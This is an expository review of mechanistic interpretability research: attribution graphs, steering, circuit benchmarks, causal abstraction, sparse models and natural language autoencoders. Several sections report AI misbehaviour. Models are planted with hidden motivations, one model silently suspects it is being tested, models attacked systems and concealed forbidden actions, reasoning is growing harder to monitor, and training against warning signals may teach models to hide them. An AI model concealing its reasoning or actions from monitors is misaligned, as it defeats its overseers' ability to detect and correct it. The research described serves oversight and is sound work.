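*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs and a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

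The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features. The researchers tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged.

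They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for the intermediate step than suppression alone, because the graph predicted a specific new answer. Replacement features for places that weren't US states sometimes had to be added at a higher strength to change the answer, so they may not fit the same mechanism as well.

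### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases, their account covers only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Interventions only partly confirm the graphs. Across pairs of features, the influence the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the frozen model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Errors also built up in Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison of transcoders with weight pieces.

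The usual intervention holds the MLP outputs over a range of layers at chosen values, so direct effects within that range automatically agree with the graph and are not independent evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

In an arithmetic example, the graph's separation into routes held up better than the exact predictions drawn from it. For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, although again only the last digit changed.

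### Reading a concept and steering with it

A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor direction for adding it. Suppose a model writes "Paris" along (1, 0) and "France" along (0.8, 0.6). A probe that responds to "Paris" but not to "France" has to read along (0.6, −0.8), because that direction has a zero dot product with (0.8, 0.6). Steering along the probe's direction changes both concepts, since adding (0.6, −0.8) to the state adds 1.67 units of "Paris" and removes 1.33 units of "France".

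Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes by using all of them to steer. They treated the lenses and the autoencoder as a translation into readable numbers and back:

z = σ(xD), then change one entry of z, then x′ = z′D⁻¹

For the logit lens, D is the unembedding and σ is the identity. The unembedding has no inverse, so the researchers used an approximate one. They made the chosen entry dominant by setting it to a multiple of the largest entry in z. For probes, they added the probe's direction to the state.

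The experiments tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a haiku, that could plausibly lead to many topics. They measured whether the chosen topic appeared in the text and whether the text still made sense, with each method changing the state by the same amount. The lenses did better than autoencoders and probes on simple, concrete topics, and the logit lens was generally the best. All the methods worked inconsistently across topics and models. They often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

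The lenses had an advantage on this test because their directions come from the matrix that turns states into words. An autoencoder also needs a correct label for each feature, and Bhalla and colleagues think wrong labels explain much of its poor result. The study therefore supports using a lens to make a model mention something concrete, but it is weaker evidence about which tool best describes a computation. In Billa's search for the best steering layer, the logit lens also did better than the tuned lens.

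### MIB: a common test for circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed prompts, paired alternatives and private test sets. In one half, a method ranks connections or components. The benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of many sizes, then runs each circuit with the rest of the model patched with activations from the paired prompt. The score is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 across those sizes, so 0 is best.

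| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

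Information flow routes, an observational method, keeps a connection if what one component writes closely resembles what the next one reads. It usually beat random ranking, but it did worse on the Mary and John task in Llama, scoring 0.83 against 0.74 for random ranking (lower is better).

Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen. On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, while the best gradient method scored 0.81. A score of 1 means that every true connection is ranked above every false one. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that it scores each connection separately, as the gradient methods do.

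The ranking also depends on the measure. On MIB, which scores logit differences, integrated gradients did best on average. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues scored accuracy on a copying task, its circuits did far worse than those from ACDC's step-by-step search.

The other half of MIB starts from a hypothesis about a variable inside the model. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. If certain features hold the position, copying them from a question whose answer is third should make the model choose the third letter. The score is the percentage of cases in which copying the features has the predicted effect. The table gives the average score over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

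| What the researchers swapped | Answer position, Llama 3.1 | A city's continent, Gemma 2 | Carried one in addition, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 77 (91) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Selected ordinary coordinates | 66 (73) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search produces the trained directions by adjusting them until swaps have the predicted effect. They perform best partly because they are optimized for what the test measures, and such a search can also find the dormant pathways described by Makelov and colleagues. Comparing coordinates with autoencoder features is fairer, since the same procedure selects each from a fixed list. The features were generally no better than the coordinates, which again counts against using autoencoders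 to find a variable researchers already have in mind.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a contest built on MIB, reports that combining several circuit-finding methods was particularly effective. Nonlinear methods improved substantially on earlier results for locating variables, but a trained map, like the tuned lens, could do some of the computation itself.

### Models with planted behaviours

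Another way to test tools is to train a model to have a known quirk and see whether an investigator can find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms". In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used seven training methods and tried to match how often each version of a quirk appeared, so that no version would be easier to find just because its quirk was stronger.

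They compared four tools:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.
- Steering adds the average difference between the trained model's states and the original model's. An investigator then reads the resulting text.
- The logit lens and the Jacobian lens decode the same difference into words. Their score is the total probability of words related to the quirk among the top 100.

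The training method made a large difference, but no ranking of the methods held for every quirk, tool and base model. One method put the quirk into part of OLMo's original training data and repeated that stage of training. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice, and it usually gave some of the lowest scores for oracles and steering. The logit lens gave a different ranking of the methods for the Italian food quirk.

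The researchers also made 96 copies by training clean models of the other architecture on text generated by models with a quirk. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the copies, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. The rate was only 5.6% in copies of quirky models that had been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. So a tool that works on one model can fail on another that behaves almost identically.

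These scores are from the best-scoring of two or three layers, and an investigator who doesn't know the quirk couldn't tell in advance which layer that would be. The tools generally did better when they were used to compare a model with the version from before the quirk was added. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. All the models were small and the quirks were harmless, so we don't know how well the results apply to deception in a large model.

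### AI agents as investigators

If combining tools requires judgement, a language model might supply some of it. Haklay and colleagues gave their Claude agent the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and asked it to explain the components of six published circuits. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. As with its choice of prompts, running the tools itself did not consistently bring the agent's explanations closer to the published ones than a single pass over fixed results did.

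Some disagreements exposed weaknesses in the published work. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so the agent may have lost marks for a correct answer.

Claude could list the heads of the Mary and John circuit from memory, so the researchers also checked whether it was using its experimental results. They mixed those results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it was not relying on memory alone.

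The researchers propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the output. They used this to score how well each grouping put similar heads together, from −1 to 1. For GPT-2 small's Mary and John circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. This tests whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of their job is right.

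### Why two tools disagree

| Explanation | Typical sign | What a second tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present but unused | A lens or probe finds it, but changing it has no effect | Patching in both directions, and several components together, helps rule out a backup |
| The model uses it, but we can't read it | Patching changes the answer, but the readings don't explain why | Another dictionary or a trained search may find a readable part |
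| The tool is at fault | The result depends on an arbitrary setting or contradicts a known mechanism | A method with different assumptions can test the same claim |

When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in Spanish, the lens readings included "Spanish", but swapping it for "French" showed that the model did not need that information. Patching is the right second tool here, although a single null result isn't conclusive.

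The opposite problem occurred when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. In its attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Patching the states at those words could still show where the relevant information was. Describing that information would require a dictionary trained on more text of this kind, or a probe that tests a specific hypothesis such as "this asks for malware".

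Sometimes no tool can find what a hypothesis describes because the hypothesis is wrong. Even the best methods in MIB had little success locating the carried one in addition. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 makes the first explanation more plausible, because it shows a model combining a last digit with rough estimates of the sum instead of carrying. But the graph is of Haiku, and MIB tested Gemma and Llama, so someone would have to trace addition in those models to know which explanation is right.

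Methods that freeze attention have an easily recognised fault, which is that they can't show why the model attended to a particular token. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out induction, the step that explains why the model attended to it. Researchers had already traced induction in simpler models with path patching. TensorLens would leave out the same step, so its agreement with the graph would not be evidence about why the head attended there.

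## Whether the combined tools can give a complete explanation

Researchers call an explanation "complete" with three different goals in mind, and the goal determines whether it matters that two tools leave out the same step.

An explanation can be complete for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues aimed for this with the Mary and John circuit, but the circuit fell short on their own completeness test.

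An explanation can also cover the whole model on every possible input. In one sense the weights already do this, because anyone who has them can compute every output. A shorter explanation would be very hard to check, because GPT-2 small's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁶⁵ prompts of 14 tokens, the length of the store sentence.

The remaining goal is an explanation that a person can understand, which a list of weights is not. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Leo Gao of OpenAI, doubts that anyone could understand a whole model, because models absorb much of the world's detail, and that is more than anyone can keep in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't fully solve the problem, because to be certain of the answer we would still have to argue that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

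Another reader of the post, a mathematician, asks whether there might be a case in between, where one could divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and find a good explanation for each, but no single explanation would hold everywhere. Attribution graphs already look a bit like this, since each one describes a single prompt.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), building on the interchange interventions described earlier. The hypothesis consists of an algorithm with named variables and a map τ that translates network states into values of those variables. The network implements the algorithm if, for every allowed intervention i,

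τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with τ(i)

So we should get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and we think one part of its state holds x + y. We run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace that part with its value from a run on (4, 5, 9). If we are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the part actually holds y + z, the output will be 1 + 14 = 15. The network would add correctly on every ordinary input in either case, so we can distinguish the two cases only by making the swap.

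If the equation held for every swap, the network and the algorithm would respond in the same way to any change in the named variables, which is a much stronger result than having the same outputs. It would not cover parts of the network that the map ignores, or inputs outside the test set. The main drawback is that someone has to think of the algorithm first. The number of swaps also grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is why the early BERT experiment needed millions of them. Researchers usually try a sample of swaps and report the percentage of correct predictions, as MIB does, but this does not guarantee that the equation holds for every swap.

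### Replacing everything that should not matter

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a different test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If a hypothesis correctly identifies which information a part of the model uses, randomising all the other information should not make the model perform worse.

Take the claim that the S-inhibition heads in the Mary and John circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. We can then replace their output with their output on any other sentence where the repeated name is in the same position. When Wang and colleagues made nearly this replacement, the logit difference fell by almost a third, so the heads must pass on something else as well. Causal scrubbing applies such replacements recursively, from the output back to the input, until every activation comes from a text that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The score is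 the share of the model's performance that survives:

recovered = (L(baseline) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(baseline) − L(model))

L is the loss, and the baseline pairs the model's outputs with the wrong texts. If the model's loss is 2.0, the baseline's is 4.0 and the scrubbed model's is 2.3, the hypothesis recovers (4.0 − 2.3) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 85% of the loss.

A high score means that the hypothesis keeps what the model needs on average for texts like those in the test, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis. If two parts always cancel each other and the hypothesis wrongly treats both as unimportant, the score stays at 100% when both replacements come from the same text. The adversarial ablations used in parameter decomposition would expose this error by changing one part without the other.

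The hypothesis has to specify everything that matters, and testing a detailed one takes many runs because each path through the model may need its own replacement text. The test is also hard to pass. According to Gao, every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones to detect any progress.

### Proving something about every input

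Neither of these tests shows what happens on inputs that nobody tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

The models are one-layer transformers, without MLP layers, that output the largest of a few numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. Running the model on all of them would be a valid proof, but it would be long and require no understanding of the model. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the weights.

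A simplified version of such a proof uses about two thousand comparisons instead of nearly 17 million runs. Suppose we check all 2,016 pairs of different numbers and find that the larger one always gets an attention score at least 5 higher. With four numbers, the head then puts at least 1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 98% of its attention on the largest. If copying the largest number favours the right answer by at least 10 logits, and attending to any other number favours a wrong answer by at most 100, the right answer still leads by at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 logits.

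If the smallest gap were 2 instead of 5, the guaranteed attention would drop to 71%, and the same calculation would give 7.1 − 28.9 = −21.8. The model might still be right on every input, but this proof couldn't show that it is, because it has to assume all the worst cases happen together.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and for a given proof length, a more faithful understanding gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle they identify is small, unstructured errors, which have to be bounded one by one because there is no way to summarise them, and the bounds add up. This happens even in one layer, so it is hard to see how the approach could work on a large language model without a much better way to handle noise.

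A compact proof comes closest to covering every input, but it certifies only accuracy. To prove that a model never schemes against its users, someone would first have to define scheming mathematically. Tensor similarity also covers all inputs, but it compares two networks without explaining either.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Thousands of different explanations of a network can pass the same test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had learned exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving more than 45,000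 explanations of a function with four possible inputs.

One neuron can support two interpretations. Suppose its value is x + y, so it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If we count any value above 0 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we count only 2 as "true", it computes "and". Editing the neuron's value could distinguish the two interpretations, since raising it from 1 to 2 should make no difference if the neuron computes "or".

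But adding interventions did not remove the ambiguity in the experiments. Méloux and colleagues started from candidate algorithms and used swaps to look for each one in the network. More than one algorithm passed, and the same algorithm could pass in several places.

The counts don't carry over to language models, because exclusive or has only four inputs on which an explanation can fail. A behaviour with millions of inputs would rule out many more candidates. Still, there are signs of a similar ambiguity in larger models, where sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both produce different pieces when researchers change the random seed.

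*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a deeper problem with causal abstraction. Most researchers use linear maps between the network and the algorithm, but causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. The paper proves that if the map can be any function, every network implements every algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

Different inputs usually produce different states in the network, so a powerful enough map can identify the input from the state and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. To change the variable, the map can select a state that happens to lead to the required output. The map then performs all the computation that we were attributing to the network, which is the most extreme form of the tuned lens's "Paris" problem.

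In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task when flexible maps were trained on them, even though a random model can't do the task. A perfect score from a flexible map is therefore meaningless unless the same kind of map fails on a random model.

### A score that can prefer the worse circuit

We need a score to choose between several circuits, and the usual one is faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one.

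They graded each circuit on faithfulness and agreement. Faithfulness is the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 prompts. Agreement is the percentage of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is correct. On the task about years, they instead checked whether the predicted year was later than the starting year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the more faithful circuit has lower agreement.

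An initial experiment, which used no search algorithms, randomly swapped some components of published circuits for others and compared the results. When values from other prompts replaced the missing parts, faithfulness scores misranked 4.4–7.8% of circuit pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models. When zeros were used instead, the rate on the task about years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those misranked pairs lowered agreement by 25.5 percentage points on average.

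They then ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method returned. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The table covers the four pretrained tasks, with replacement values from other prompts.

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average agreement lost in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
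| The same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The misranking rates are high, but a typical mistake means choosing a circuit that is right 97% of the time over one that is right 98% of the time. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because one measure covers the whole distribution and the other only the top answer. Changing the metric doesn't help much, though. The logit difference and the probability difference misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs on the same tasks, and in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher.

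Their explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it does what the model does. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored random selections of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 of the 100, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where signals enter, typically 17 connections, was enough.

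That is decent evidence that the replacements contribute to the problem. However, 50 attempts are a lot, and it would also help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The agreement grade isn't a neutral view of the model's normal behaviour either, because computing it also involves replacing signals with values from other prompts. On one task, completing documentation for Python code, the published circuit matched the model only 34% of the time, and three of the four search methods did slightly better on average.

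Geng and colleagues show that a better search doesn't help if the score then rejects the better result. They don't claim to have measured whether a circuit is the true mechanism, since a circuit can match the model's answers through a different mechanism. They offer no replacement score, because the restored signals might give a circuit information that it could not have computed.

### Restricting the maps and preferring simple explanations

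The obvious answer to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. A linear map has too few parameters to hold a lookup table for a large set of inputs, so when it passes a demanding test, most of the computation must happen in the network rather than the map. But this restriction assumes that models store their variables linearly. If they don't, as with the months that form a circle, a linear test may reject a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues refer to this dilemma in their paper's title, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

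One could also add up the lengths of the algorithm, the map and the list of cases where they fail, and prefer the explanation with the shortest total. A lookup table would score badly because it needs an entry for every input. But two explanations may be equally short, as with the "or" and "and" readings of a neuron, and the shortest explanation can leave out something real, as the six-piece circuit for "The princess lost" did.

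Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a unique explanation. For some purposes, it may be enough that an explanation lets us predict what the model does and work out how to change it. That standard seems adequate for repairing a biased classifier. It is less reassuring when we want to know whether a model is hiding something, because two explanations that fit every test so far may still make different predictions for the input we are worried about.

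### Models built to be explained

Another approach is to train the model so that there is less to disentangle. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained these models on Python code, then pruned them to find the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks.

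One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit for this task, an early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other indicating which kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. A person can follow the whole circuit down to individual weights.

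Gao compares this with the Mary and John circuit, which has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The new circuits handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and fully understanding one often takes only a day's work. They also pass a stricter ablation, which sets the rest of the model to its average over all the pretraining text rather than over sentences of the same type, so the averaged activations aren't already suited to the task.

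The comparison is a little unfair, as Gao acknowledges, because OpenAI built a new model to be understood while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, so the explanations are complete only for single behaviours, not for a whole model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody will build a commercial model this way. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

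Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model from 2018, and to learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. He also suggests linking a sparse model to an existing one with trained connections, so that researchers can use the sparse model to explain how the existing one handles a narrow range of inputs. OpenAI has only preliminary results on this.

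In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata thinks that ordinary models may not need the help. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who was among the first to describe superposition in image models, now believes that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. With architectural changes that others had introduced to improve learning, the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model, rose from almost zero to 99–100%. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction (positive or negative), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

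On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs began by detecting one pattern and gradually added related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is typical, researchers could study neurons directly instead of having to choose between dictionaries that depend on the random seed.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, considers the work well thought through but returns to the original purpose of interpretability, which was to explain and anticipate problems when models behave in new ways in unexpected situations. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not predict what the neuron will do on text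 unlike any in the sample. Even with a label for every neuron, we still wouldn't know how the billions of connections between them produce an answer.

### The argument over the goal

Researchers who know these results still disagree about whether to pursue full explanations. Sharkey and colleagues treat the failures of current methods as a list of open problems. Developers design a training process and never need to understand the model it produces, so nobody will gain that understanding by accident. Without it, we have a weaker basis for controlling, monitoring or trusting models. Sharkey has since worked on parameter decomposition, an attempt to solve some of those problems.

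Gao gives two arguments. The first compares interpretability with debugging. A programmer can add print statements to faulty code and learn a little each time, or use a debugger and discover at once that several assumptions were wrong. Testing a model from the outside is like using print statements, and it works worst when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be pretending to share its developers' goals. The second argument is that if we don't know why a safety method works, we won't know when it will stop working, and future models will probably be very different from the ones we test it on. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks the possible benefits justify the risk and that the field can measure its progress well enough in the meantime.

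The commenter who doubts that anyone could understand a whole model replies that even if we give up on certainty and ask only for good arguments that an answer is probably right, self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make those arguments hard to find in practice. It is also unclear how this weaker goal differs from the more modest ones. But the same commenter likes most of the research that Gao wants to see and expects it to hold up better on future models, so the two may disagree more about the slogan than about what to do.

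Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for modest goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse engineering during the previous year. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, checks that interpretability researchers are well placed to help, and measures progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a later safety problem and have a measurable result.

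The case for this approach is that reconstruction scores can improve and circuits can get neater for years without anyone being able to do anything new. Testing on a proxy task reveals this quickly, and a practical test of this kind led the same team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Partial understanding can also be very useful. An investigator can use evidence that a model represents its input as a likely test without knowing how every layer contributed to that representation.

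The main risk is that proxy tasks favour methods that work on current models. A second commenter on Gao's post adds that many practical methods find a warning signal and then push the model to lower it, which may teach the model to hide the signal rather than drop the behaviour. A deeper understanding might let us fix the cause instead, but the two sides differ most on whether it will arrive in time.

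In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the aim of a complete explanation. They compare AI models with other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions, and note that meteorologists don't forecast storms by following molecules. Because a large model fills terabytes, they argue, any explanation a person could grasp would have to leave out nearly everything, including the odd exceptions that matter for safety. They add that years of work and money have gone into one promising technique after another and produced little that developers can use. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and studying how to read and control them.

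This is a strong argument against the hope of understanding a whole frontier model, but a weaker one against explaining one behaviour at a time. The quotation mark circuit and the addition routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are real findings about mechanisms, even if incomplete. Meteorologists, too, use the physics of air and water. The top-down methods are also less of an alternative than the title suggests. A direction for honesty can work through a dormant pathway, or detect a concept without controlling it, and researchers can find out by tracing what later layers do with the direction.

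### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of full understanding. In 2025 its chief executive, Amodei, described the goal as a highly precise MRI "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved its focus to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

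Part of the reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. The update gives at least as much weight to new demand. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking".

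Two of the largest groups that once worked towards full reverse engineering now spend most of their effort elsewhere. This doesn't show that full explanation is impossible, since a team can believe in a long-term project and still put it aside for urgent work it can do now. According to Lindsey, the more tractable approach has been to translate internal states into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

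### Describing a state in sentences

The most developed of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses a state and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a piece of English text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

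state → verbaliser → text → reconstructor → rebuilt state

The verbaliser takes a state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and predicts the original state. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples by ordinary regression.

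That reward does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both on summaries of texts written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The rebuilt states explain about 30–40% of the variance after training on the summaries alone, and 60–80% after full training.

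Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's state helped researchers find out why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

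The descriptions also have some causal support. After the first line of a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's state. When the steering was strong enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time and sometimes gave odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

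Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test on a Claude model that the company had trained to have a hidden motivation. An AI investigator with the new tool found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. The new tool was a clear improvement, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

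Researchers have used the tool to look for suspicions that a model doesn't voice. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these readings against what the model "really" believed, but they are higher in tests than in real conversations, as one would expect.

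Descriptions can also be wrong. The one for the rabbit couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The researchers find that such inventions usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. An invented line of reasoning is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which we can check against the prompt, so Anthropic tries to confirm important readings with other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every state it describes.

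A natural language autoencoder describes what a state contains, but not which heads put the information there or which later layers use it. Its translator is also a language model that nobody has explained. However, the autoencoder can express "the user may be a Russian speaker writing in English". The logit lens can't put this into single tokens, and a sparse autoencoder could represent it only if it had the right features.
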